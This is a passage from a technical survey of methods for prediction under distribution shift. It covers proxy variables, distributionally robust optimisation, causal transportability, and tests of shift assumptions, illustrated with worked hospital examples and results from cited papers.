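$$\mathbb E_q[Y\mid x]=\sum_{w,c}h(w,c)\,q(w,c\mid x).$$

In the film example, 67.5% of source patients with type A films live in the district and 72.5% are ill. For type C the figures are 42.5% and 37.5%. A straight line through these two points is

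$$\text{illness rate}=-0.22+1.4\times\text{share living in the district}.$$

In the target, 40% of patients with type B films live in the district, so the predicted illness rate is −0.22 + 1.4 × 0.40 = 0.34. This is correct, and calculating it didn't require estimating the number or size of the subgroups.

This only works if the target data include the proxy. They must also include the concept, unless there are several labelled source environments with different mixes of subgroups. In that case the concept isn't needed anywhere, but there must be at least as many source environments as subgroups, and at least as many proxy values, and further rank conditions must hold. When the hidden variable is continuous, like income measured exactly, a bridge function can fit every source environment and still fail in the next one, as an example from Tsai and colleagues shows. No finite number of environments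 rules this out without further assumptions, such as smoothness. If the concept is available, the hidden variable can be continuous, but the inputs must vary enough with that variable.

In three simulated tasks with several source environments, the method's AUCs were 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857. Ordinary training on the pooled sources scored 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848, and training on labelled target data scored 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888.

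Tsai and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real chest X-rays, in which the task was to predict whether a film shows no abnormality. They resampled the data so that 10% of women and 90% of men in the source had clear films, then varied the relation between sex and clear films in the target. The proxy was the patient's age, and the concept was a numerical encoding of the radiologist's report. The version with concepts recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the target. However, the labels came from the radiologists' reports, so a hospital that had these reports could probably have taken the labels directly from them.

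The version with two source environments and no concept barely improved on training with pooled data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise. The share of women with clear films was 10% in one source and 20% in the other.

### Methods that need fewer variables

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, use a proxy without a concept, and need the proxy only in the source. They split the observed relation between input and proxy into two parts:

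$$p(w\mid x)=\sum_u p(w\mid u)\,p(u\mid x).$$

Without further assumptions, this split isn't unique. In the film example, the share of patients living in the district ranges from 42.5% for type C films to 67.5% for type A. These figures fit two subgroups with shares of 30% and 80%, each including all three types of film. They also fit two subgroups with shares of 42.5% and 67.5%, where all type C films come from the first subgroup and all type A films come from the second.

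Prashant and colleagues therefore assume that each subgroup has some input that reveals it with probability at least $\eta > 1/2$. Up to relabelling of the subgroups, the recovered $p(u\mid x)$ then has an error of at most order $(1-\eta)/(2\eta-1)$. If each subgroup has an input that reveals it with certainty, the recovery is exact. In the film example, no film reveals a subgroup with certainty, and the method would give the wrong rates. The team argues that detailed inputs make the assumption more realistic, because each additional informative feature helps distinguish the subgroups.

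Several source environments can replace the proxy, and Prashant and colleagues require labels from only one of them. But their theorem covers only the subgroups, not the label probabilities within each. If a film is equally likely to come from either subgroup in the labelled source, its illness rate of 0.55 could be the average of subgroup rates of 0.9 and 0.2, or of 0.7 and 0.4. The method trains a separate predictor for each subgroup, with most of the network shared between them, so the subgroup predictions for such films depend on how the network generalises from other films.

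Tests of the method used American census data. In the three tasks with a proxy, a subgroup that made up 5% of the source made up 95% of the target. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% for predicting employment, from 77.6% to 80.9% for public health insurance, and from 55.2% to 65.8% for long commutes. The proxies in the insurance and commuting tasks were artificial. In a task with several sources, predicting whether people had moved house, accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

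A proxy can even be the only variable observed in the target. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, prove this for a different quantity, the effect of an intervention. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, survival among those who received it is a poor guide to what the drug would do for everyone. Let $E$ be the source environment. They show that the probability of outcome $y$ if everyone in the target received treatment $x$ is

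$$q(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid E,x)\,P(W\mid E,x)^{\dagger}\,Q(W).$$

The dagger marks a generalised inverse. The formula finds a weighted combination of the source environments whose proxy frequencies match the target's, then applies the same weights to the outcomes. It requires the proxy frequencies among treated patients to vary across environments in at least as many independent ways as there are subgroups. Without this condition, the effect is in general not identifiable.

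Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues tested the method on hotel searches by predicting how likely a user is to click on a hotel if the site puts it first in the results. They treated each hotel as an environment and used price as a proxy for the hotel's hidden qualities. Unusually, the predictions could be checked against the true probabilities, because the travel site Expedia had shown some users the hotels in random order. The method used no clicks from the 18 target hotels, and its average error on them was 4.4 percentage points. The uncorrected pooled click rate from the source hotels had an error of 5.1 points, so the improvement was small.

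*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that proxies distinguish all the subgroups. It gives the example of an inspector who judges the quality of drones from several manufacturers but can't tell some quality levels apart. The method groups together all hidden values that produce the same proxy distribution. The target prediction is identifiable if the source environments mix these groups in enough different ways, because the target's mix is then a combination of the sources' mixes.

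This works only if the differences the proxy misses are irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose two subgroups have the same films and the same proxy rates, but illness rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Replacing one with the other in the target would change the right prediction but leave all the unlabelled data unchanged. Rahiminasab and colleagues address this with a compatibility assumption, which they say isn't directly testable.

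Their algorithm also chooses which proxies to collect and uses a few labelled target examples. On data based on a trial with premature infants, its mean squared error under the largest shift was 0.067, compared with 0.110 for Tsai and colleagues' method and 0.086 for training on the target labels alone. The infants' characteristics were real, but the team simulated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome.

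*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) replaces subgroups with a more detailed hidden structure. It separates the hidden variables relevant to the label into the label's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. It proves that each group can be recovered under an assumption about how the hidden variables are connected. If that assumption holds, a hospital could adjust for a change in the causes of a disease separately from a change in its symptoms.

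## Can the target be bounded when it cannot be identified?

Suppose the builders know the illness rate in each subgroup but have no data from the target hospital. They cannot work out how common each subgroup is there, so they cannot calculate the right prediction, but they can still calculate a range for it.

Take the film of type B again. Among patients with this film, the probability of illness is 0.9 in subgroup 1 and 0.2 in subgroup 2, and in the source both subgroups are equally likely. If a share $q$ of the target patients with this film belong to subgroup 1, their probability of illness is

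$$0.9\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.2+0.7\,q.$$

With no information about $q$, the answer lies anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. If each subgroup makes up between 10% and 90% of these patients, it lies between 0.27 and 0.83. More source data would not narrow either range. Both ranges assume that the illness rates within the subgroups stay fixed. Without that assumption, the range is 0 to 1.

A range is sometimes enough for a decision. If doctors treat patients whose probability of illness is above 0.5, they can't decide from a range of 0.27 to 0.83, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. But if they instead assume that subgroup 1 makes up at least half of these patients, the range is 0.55 to 0.9, and they should treat the patients regardless of the exact mix.

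A model that must output one number needs a further rule for choosing it. If the true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $f$, the expected squared error is $f^2+p(1-2f)$. Predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 for every $p$, and any other prediction gives a larger error for some $p$ between 0.27 and 0.83. So 0.5 has the lowest worst-case error, but it is no more informative than a coin toss. If the goal is instead to minimize the largest possible distance from the true probability, the best choice is the midpoint, 0.55.

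### Preparing for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the worst-case approach to whole distributions. The builders choose a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that the target might have, and look for the rule with the lowest error under the worst of them:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ R_Q(f).$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets include implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance.

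Newer methods often use all distributions within some distance of the source. One family of distances, the φ-divergences, compares probabilities:

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_x p(x)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right).$$

With $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$, changing the subgroup mix from 50:50 to 90:10 gives a divergence of 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64. The 10–90% limit in the film example therefore allows the same mixes as a ball of radius 0.64 around the source mix.

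The distributions in such a ball may differ from the source only in how common each kind of case is. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that for some divergences, including the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ball contains no distribution with support outside the source's. If the training hospitals never X-ray children, a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius leaves out every distribution that includes children, so it gives no protection when the model is used on a children's ward.

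The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball can include distributions with new inputs near old ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes two extremes, in which a radius of zero gives ordinary training and a large enough radius means preparing for the worst single case.

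Somebody has to choose the distance and the radius, and these choices can decide the answer. In the example with six odd and six even points, suppose the distance between two labeled points is the gap between their inputs, plus 1 if their labels differ. World 0, where the even points have the same label as the odd ones, is 0.087 from the source, and World 1 is 1.087 away. A ball of radius 0.1 around the source contains only World 0. A ball of radius 1.1 contains both worlds, so no rule can guarantee an error below 1/2.

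If the data record several hospitals, $\mathcal Q$ can instead contain every mixture of them. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors at each hospital, so the worst mixture is always a single hospital. Group DRO therefore minimises the error at the worst recorded hospital. The rule it learns can still rely on a spurious feature, as Arjovsky and colleagues showed, so group DRO protects the target only if the target is a mixture of the recorded hospitals.

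Other sets contain the results of known transformations, such as small changes to an image. Adversarial training, which trains a model on changes designed to mislead it, is closely related. These methods require someone to specify the right transformation in advance. According to *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025), adversarial training makes a model about as robust as ordinary training does when the changes it encounters in use differ from those in training.

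### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

The example of predicting illness from bacteria ($X_1$) and drug dose ($X_2$) shows both risks. The hospitals differ only in $\mu$, which measures how strongly the dose depends on illness. If we assume that $\mu$ stays between 1 and 2, the linear rule with the smallest worst-case error is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, and its error is at most 0.5. This guarantee doesn't apply to a hospital with $\mu=-1$, where the error is 3.5.

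If we widen the range to run from −1 to 2, the rule with the best worst-case performance is the invariant one, which uses bacteria alone. It is much safer at the unusual hospital but less accurate at hospitals like the recorded ones. Whether the extra protection justifies the lost accuracy depends on how likely the unusual hospital is, and a set of possible distributions doesn't include that probability.

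A very wide set can also give no extra protection. Suppose $\mathcal Q$ contains every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the source. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows that sets of this kind are divergence balls. A rule with an overall error of 5% could have all its errors in one such subpopulation, where its error would be 25%. For every rule, the worst-case error is five times the ordinary error, up to 100%. The rule with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and ordinary training would have found it.

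In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a related result, that robust training for classification with φ-divergences produces a classifier that fits the training distribution exactly. They attribute this partly to the loss functions used in classification and partly to the set containing too wide a variety of distributions.

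Some of the subpopulations in these sets are implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a laboratory testing example in which the worst 20% subpopulation has doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper instead proposes sets in which chosen parts of the distribution change according to a few parameters, as with $\mu$ in the dosing example.

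Another way to narrow the set is to let only the frequencies of inputs change, which again assumes covariate shift. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) tested this approach by training on red wines and predicting the quality of white ones. The approach reduced the worst-case error, while methods that also let the labels change freely had difficulty with the shift. The theory did not guarantee this improvement, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines.

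### Shifts in a new direction

Sometimes the data do not even determine which distributions belong in the set. Kostin and colleagues study this in a linear model where hidden factors can affect both the inputs and the label, and environments differ by shifts in the inputs. Comparing environments reveals an input's effect on the label only if that input has shifted among them.

Suppose the training hospitals differ in their patients' ages but are all at sea level. At a hospital in the mountains, the altitude would lower every patient's blood oxygen. Low oxygen may be correlated with illness at the training hospitals because lung disease causes both, so their data wouldn't show how much illness the altitude itself would cause.

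Let $\beta$ be the unknown effect of oxygen, $b$ the weight a rule gives it, and $s$ the typical size of the shift. The shift adds $(\beta-b)^2s^2$ to the squared error. If we know only that $\beta$ lies between $-C$ and $C$, the worst case is

$$(C+|b|)^2s^2.$$

With $C=1$, a rule that ignores oxygen adds at most $s^2$ to the error, while a rule with $b=0.5$ can add $2.25\,s^2$. For large shifts, the rule with the lowest worst-case error gives oxygen no weight, although oxygen improves predictions at every recorded hospital. For small shifts, it gives oxygen some weight. The limit $C$ is another assumption, and without it the worst-case error has no upper bound.

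Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity data, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from that of three others. The training data included experiments that knocked out one of the three predictor genes. Existing robust methods did best when the test data contained only that same knockout. As the share of other knockouts rose, those methods fell further short of the best achievable performance, and the method that allowed for shifts in new directions generalised better.

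### What a marked causal graph adds

Sets based on distance treat a new scanner and a new strain of a disease alike if they change the distribution by the same amount. People who know the hospitals can use a causal graph to specify which mechanisms might differ. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl introduced the theory of transportability to work out what such knowledge implies for an unseen environment. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) extends the theory to predictions based on any summary of the inputs.

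A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra arrows. For each source, these arrows point to every variable whose mechanism might differ between that source and the target. A variable without such an arrow has the same mechanism in both. A prediction is transportable if all causal models that fit the diagram and the source data give the same prediction for the target.

For example, suppose that a risk factor affects the chance of illness, and illness affects a test result. Hospital 1 has the same relation between risk factor and illness as the target but uses a different test. Hospital 2 uses the target's test but has a different relation between risk factor and illness. Nobody has any data from the target. Among patients with the risk factor, the rates are as follows:

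| | Ill | Positive test if ill | Positive test if healthy | Ill after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Hospital 2 | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Target | 30%, from Hospital 1 | 90%, from Hospital 2 | 30%, from Hospital 2 | 56% |

By Bayes's rule, the target figure is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or about 56%. Mixing the two hospitals' data cannot produce this figure, because every mixture gives between 72% and 75%. A search for invariant features would also fail, because both the illness rate and the test's behaviour differ between the sources. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim ran simulations in which the right prediction similarly required combining parts of two sources. This method beat the best invariant predictor, while ERM did only slightly better than guessing and did not improve with more data.

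They also consider what is possible without the diagram, replacing it with the assumption that the target shares every mechanism that all the sources share. Together with a condition that rules out coincidences, this makes a prediction transportable exactly when it is the same in all the sources. In the example above, that would rule out the correct 56%. The assumption is weaker than the diagram, and it also cannot exclude a target identical to one of the sources. An expert could rule this out in their example, which uses economic data from the United States and China to make predictions about India.

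Even a correct diagram may only narrow a probability in the target to a range. Suppose covariate shift holds, and patients with only symptom A are ill with probability 0.9, while patients with only symptom B are ill with probability 0.2. If a model receives just the number of symptoms, the probability of illness for a patient with one symptom could be anything between 0.2 and 0.9 in the target, depending on how common each symptom is there. If the model receives the symptoms themselves, there is no such range, because under covariate shift both probabilities stay the same in the target.

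### Finding the worst target that fits the graph

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate the highest error a predictor could have in any target that fits the diagram and the source data. Infinitely many hidden causes are possible, but for discrete variables a finite description is enough. If one binary variable $X$ causes another, $Y$, hidden causes can affect $Y$ only by selecting which of four rules it follows: $Y$ is always 0, always 1, equal to $X$, or the opposite of $X$. A model therefore needs only the joint probabilities of these rules and $X$. The source data and the diagram constrain these probabilities, and an optimisation algorithm searches the values still allowed for the worst case.

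For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a neural-network search. In one artificial example, the label depends on ten causes and on noise that flips it 20% of the time. A feature $W$ reveals the noise almost perfectly in both sources, but its mechanism and those of the ten causes might change in the target. Another feature, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, and its mechanism stays fixed.

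A rule based on the causes and $W$ had an error of at most 4% in the sources, but 90% in the worst target the search found. A rule based on the causes alone has an error of 20% everywhere. The rule with the lowest worst-case error used only $Z$, which is an effect of the label, and its error was about 5% in the worst target found. The true worst-case errors are close to 100% for the rule that uses $W$ and 10% for the one that uses $Z$, because the target could make $W$ disagree with the label every time. The ranking stays the same, but an incomplete search can make a guarantee look better than it is.

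To find a good rule, and not only evaluate one, they use a game between two algorithms, a learner and an adversary. They call it causal robust optimisation (CRO):

1. The learner starts with some prediction rule.
2. The adversary searches for a target distribution that fits the assumptions and makes the current rule's error as high as possible.
3. The adversary's distribution joins a growing collection.
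4. The learner finds the rule with the lowest worst-case error over the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the worst-case error stops rising.

On coloured digits, the adversary first produced a target where green nearly always went with one label, and the learner relied on colour. The adversary then reversed the colours, and with both versions in the collection, the learner switched to shape. CRO's worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible with this label noise, compared with 65% for IRM, 90% for group DRO and 95% for ERM. Unlike the other methods, CRO had the diagram, which specified that only the colour mechanism could change.

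### Splitting a prediction into two parts

For photographs, nobody can draw a graph with every relevant variable. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes much less about the graph. It assumes that a hidden cause $U$ affects both the input and the label, and that the mechanism that produces the label from the input and $U$ is the same everywhere.

In their main example, people answer moral questions. Their values affect both which questions they choose to answer and what they answer. Predicting the answer to a question $x$ then has two parts. The first, which they call abduction, infers what kind of person probably answered it. The second, deduction, predicts how such a person would answer:

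$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u \underbrace{P(u\mid x)}_{\text{abduction}}\ \underbrace{P(y\mid x,u)}_{\text{deduction}}.$$

The abduction part may change with another group of people, but a person with given values would still answer a given question the same way. The formula for latent subgroups has the same split, but here nobody has recorded the subgroups or a proxy for them.

The source data fix the sum and leave its parts open. The source prediction of 0.55 for type B films could have arisen in many ways, which disagree about what happens if subgroup 1 falls to 20% of these patients:

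| Illness rates in the two subgroups | Source mix | Source prediction | Prediction after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 50:50 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 50:50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 0 | 55:45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the hidden cause completely determines the label, so changing the mix can produce any prediction from 0 to 1. An invariant deduction part is therefore not enough to give a useful range. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions about the hidden cause.

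Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that a pretrained network encodes both parts linearly. The network turns an input into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and for environment $s$ the two parts are

$$P^s(u\mid x)=\operatorname{softmax}(A_s^\top\phi(x)),\qquad P(y=1\mid x,u)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(D^\top\phi(x)).$$

The softmax and sigmoid functions turn scores into probabilities, with one entry for each value of $u$. The matrix $A_s$ varies between environments, while $D$ is the same in all of them. Researchers have often found concepts encoded as directions in such lists of numbers, which motivates these formulas but, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge, does not imply their exact form.

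Linearity makes it possible to construct new environments with an operation they call a representation transplant. Let $L$ be a matrix with $A_s^\top L=I$ for every environment, including the target, and $D^\top L=0$. To move a representation $w=\phi(x)$ from environment $s$ to environment $t$, calculate

$$Tw=w+L(A_s^\top-A_t^\top)w.$$

Multiplying by $A_t^\top$ gives $A_t^\top Tw=A_s^\top w$, and multiplying by $D^\top$ gives $D^\top Tw=D^\top w$. Both parts of the prediction are the same for $Tw$ in the new environment as for $w$ in the old one, so the known source prediction for $w$ also applies to the new input $Tw$.

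This works only if the new input can occur there, so the method assumes closure, meaning that every transplanted representation corresponds to a possible input in the other environment. The adversary in this version of CRO searches over the matrices and a candidate rule for the target's labels. It incurs a penalty if its choices fit the source labels badly or if transplants between sources land far from real source inputs. Closure for the target remains an assumption because there are no target inputs to compare with.

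If all the assumptions hold, the source data are unlimited, and every search finds its optimum, CRO achieves the lowest possible worst-case error over the targets the assumptions allow. Under some limits on the classifiers, if closure fails by a small distance, the guaranteed error rises at most in proportion to that distance.

### How well the 2026 method works on images

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested CRO on Colored MNIST, with both source environments recorded and the relation between colour and label reversed in the target. They also tested it on two collections of real images, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and OfficeHome (65 kinds of object in four visual styles). In each collection, they held out each style in turn and averaged the accuracies.

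| Method | Colored MNIST, reversed colour | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| SagNet | 10.3% | 86.3% | 68.1% |
| CRO | 76.0% | 84.6% | 69.3% |

On Colored MNIST, CRO was about as accurate as shape alone allows, while all 14 other methods in the full comparison scored about 10%. IRM scored far below the 66.4% that Lin and colleagues got with it on a similar test. Much of this difference is probably due to the protocol here, which chooses each method's settings by accuracy on held-out source images, where colour is a better predictor than shape. CRO followed the same protocol. Its success is consistent with the impossibility result for pooled data, because the two recorded environments show that colour is less stable than shape.

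CRO also requires a guess at how many values the hidden cause can take. Its error in the reversed-colour test stayed near 23% for guesses up to 113. The error rose to about 90% at 128, the full length of the network's list of numbers, because too few directions were left to represent shape.

On real images, CRO had the highest average on OfficeHome but did slightly worse than ERM on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that drawing style in PACS changes the deduction part too, since the same outline can suggest one object in a sketch and another in a photograph. They took the other methods' scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier experiments but started CRO from a network pretrained with a particular kind of image augmentation, which may have contributed to its small lead on OfficeHome.

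## How far can the assumptions be checked?

An assumption is testable with a given kind of data if it rules out some pattern the data could show. Otherwise, no sample, however large, can count against it. The table sorts some of the main assumptions by the data that could refute them.

| Data | Assumption the data could refute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data alone | The classifier's outputs distinguish the labels, as the label-shift correction requires | The outputs have the same frequencies for every label |
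| Recorded environments | A feature is invariant | Its relation to the label differs between two recorded environments |
| Unlabelled target inputs | The source covers every target input | Some target inputs are unlike any in the source |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Label shift | No mix of the source's labels reproduces the target inputs |
| Labelled target data | Covariate shift | Patients with the same test result have a different illness rate in the target |
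| Labelled target data | Some rule in the class does well on both source and target | Every rule in the class has a high error on one of them |
| Nothing available before deployment | The next hospital comes from the same population as the recorded ones | Only data from later hospitals |
| Nothing available before deployment | Conditions at the target will stay as they are | Only later data from the target |

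### What unlabelled target inputs can refute

The medical test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Under label shift, the share of positive tests in the target is a weighted average of these two rates, so it must lie between 30% and 90%. If 95% of a large target sample tested positive, that would show label shift to be false, even without any diagnoses. The 78% in the earlier example lies inside the range, so it is consistent with label shift, but it also fits covariate shift, which gives a different illness rate.

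A test that gives a numerical score provides a stricter check, because the whole distribution of scores has to fit. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, show that if label shift holds for the score, there must be some share $p$ between 0 and 1 with

$$p\,F_{\text{ill}}+(1-p)\,F_{\text{healthy}}=F_{\text{target}}.$$

$F_{\text{ill}}$ and $F_{\text{healthy}}$ are the score distributions of ill and healthy source patients, and $F_{\text{target}}$ is that of all target patients. The procedure finds the $p$ that brings the mixture $pF_{\text{ill}} + (1-p)F_{\text{healthy}}$ closest to $F_{\text{target}}$. It then simulates how large the remaining gap would be by chance if label shift held.

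The procedure can miss a violation. In one of their simulations, healthy source patients score around 0, ill ones score around 2, and 60% of target patients are ill. Suppose healthy patients in the target also score around 2, perhaps because another condition there affects the test. The label-shift assumption is then false, but the target scores look exactly like those of ill source patients. The equation holds with $p=1$, so the check detects no violation, and the label-shift correction implies that every target patient is ill.

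Lipton and colleagues also describe a test for label shift. It assumes that $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed and checks whether the label frequencies have changed, so a positive result is no evidence that the assumption was right.

Latent subgroup shift can be checked in a similar way if the source data record the subgroups. In the film example, type B made up 20% of the films in each subgroup, so it must make up 20% of any mixture of them. A share of 25% in a large target sample would refute the assumption. The actual target counts were consistent with latent subgroup shift, but they were also consistent with label shift, which gave the wrong illness rate.

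Covariate shift has no such implication. Given any distribution of target inputs, we can pair it with the source's $P(Y\mid X)$ and choose any labels for inputs the source lacks. The result satisfies covariate shift and matches the target inputs exactly, so no collection of unlabelled films could refute the assumption. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example for invariant features, in which labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs do not determine which of two axes a classifier should use.

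### Learners that may refuse

A learner can also use unlabelled target inputs to decide whether to give any guarantee at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and then either outputs a rule or refuses. It must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

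- **Soundness:** if the learner outputs a rule, the rule's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner outputs a rule.

In the basic version, a single rule from a known class correctly labels all source and target inputs. The target inputs can follow any distribution, but the source inputs must follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution.

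Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the true rule labels them by which side of a line through the origin they fall on. From the source data, the learner finds the line's direction to within 1 degree. Labels then remain uncertain only in two thin wedges along the learned line, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees. If source inputs are spread evenly in all directions, about 1.1% of them fall in the wedges. The learner then measures the share of target inputs there. If that share is also about 1%, the target error can't be much above 1%, and the learner outputs its rule. If the share is 30%, it refuses to output the rule.

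This method needs too many samples for lines that may lie far from the origin, so Klivans and colleagues combine it with another. The learner compares averages of products of the inputs, up to some number of factors, between source and target. It makes no predictions if they differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the source labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so if these averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target.

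The new learners also have a computational advantage over the older bound by Ben-David and colleagues. That bound uses a distance between source and target inputs that can be estimated from a moderate sample, but every known algorithm for calculating it takes exponential time, even for linear rules. The new learners avoid calculating the distance, and they run in polynomial time for linear rules through the origin. Some other classes remain hard, such as rules in which an additional symptom can never change a diagnosis from ill to healthy. With $d$ symptoms, ordinary learning of such rules takes time that grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt d}$, but a learner that also certifies its rule needs time exponential in $d$.

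The certificate relies on the assumption that some rule fits the labels in both source and target. If no rule does, the guarantee weakens to a constant times λ, the best joint error, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and the twelve-point example showed that the learner's data do not determine λ. Completeness is also a weak requirement because it covers only targets whose inputs haven't shifted, so a learner could refuse after every harmless change of scanner and still satisfy the definition.

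### What target labels buy

Labels from the target make it easy to distinguish label shift from covariate shift in the medical test example. The test's accuracy would be 86% under label shift and 77.75% under covariate shift. If the true accuracy is 86%, about 180 randomly chosen patients with known diagnoses are enough to reject 77.75% at the 5% level with 80% probability. Comparing illness rates, which would be 80% under label shift and 61.25% under covariate shift, takes only about 50 patients.

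If the builders chose a correction in advance, they can check it as diagnoses arrive. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, takes the probability that the corrected model gave to each patient's actual outcome and divides it by the probability that the source model gave. For the medical test these ratios are:

| Patient | Source model | Corrected for label shift | Ratio |
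|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, ill | 75% | 92.3% | 1.23 |
| Positive test, healthy | 25% | 7.7% | 0.31 |
| Negative test, ill | 12.5% | 36.4% | 2.91 |
| Negative test, healthy | 87.5% | 63.6% | 0.73 |

The builders multiply the ratios as patients arrive. If the source model's probabilities are right for the target, the chance that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. This bound holds however often the builders check the product, so they can stop as soon as it exceeds 20. If the label-shift correction is right, that takes about 25 patients on average, according to Choi's approximation.

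Crossing the threshold is evidence for the corrected model over the uncorrected one, but it does not show that the correction is exactly right, because a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size can also pass. The 5% limit depends on the source model's probabilities being accurate, since a badly calibrated model could lose the comparison even if nothing had shifted.

Covariate shift is harder to refute in general than in this example, where there are only two possible inputs and each occurs many times in both hospitals. X-ray films, by contrast, never repeat exactly. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that if inputs are continuous, no valid test can detect any violation more often than it raises false alarms. This is partly because, as with the odd and even points, any difference between the labels of neighbouring source and target inputs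 could come from one fixed rule whose labels alternate over very small distances. Tests become possible if we assume, for example, that similar inputs have similar label probabilities.

These tests still need labels from the target, although *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) allows the target sample to be much smaller than the source sample. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) points to a further difficulty when inputs common in one distribution are rare in the other. A large shift in the inputs creates this situation.

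The number of labels needed also depends on how detailed a guarantee the builders want. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proposes an audit for models that output a set of possible diagnoses. Suppose there are ten diagnoses, and the set must include each one for at least 90% of the patients who have it. To guarantee this for all ten with 95% confidence, the audit needs at least 57 labelled target patients with each diagnosis. If a diagnosis has fewer, the audit keeps the guarantee by including that diagnosis in every patient's set, which is safe but gives no information about who has it. If 1% of patients have a particular diagnosis, finding 57 cases takes about 5,700 randomly chosen patients.

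All these labels answer the question for one hospital. The next hospital needs its own.

### Comparing recorded environments

A test of invariance compares a feature's relation to the label across recorded environments. It may miss a real difference if the samples are too small, a problem that more data can solve. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of chest X-rays of pneumonia patients at one hospital and 75% at another. With 100 pneumonia cases from each, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference only about 14% of the time.

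Tests on the existing records can refute invariance by finding a counterexample, but they can't establish that it holds at a new hospital. If the shadow appears in exactly 80% of pneumonia films at both recorded hospitals, the rate at a third could still be 80% or 40%. By the two-worlds argument, a test on the existing records would reject invariance equally often in both cases.

Holding out each hospital in turn, as with the scanner models earlier, imitates the move to a new one. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. The usual method splits the recordings at random, so every source appears in both training and test data. It systematically overestimated performance at a new source. Estimates from holding out whole sources had almost no bias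 but varied more.

With only five held-out hospitals, the variation in accuracy between them matters. Suppose their accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If hospitals are random draws and their accuracies follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate for the average over all hospitals, and about 15 points either side for a single new hospital.

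The five sources that Leinonen and colleagues used are doubtful as random draws, since three are Chinese, one is American and one is mainly German. One of the Chinese sources used a different system of diagnostic codes, which the team translated with the help of two cardiologists. A low score on that source could therefore come from different patients or from an imperfect translation.

### Measuring how much environments differ

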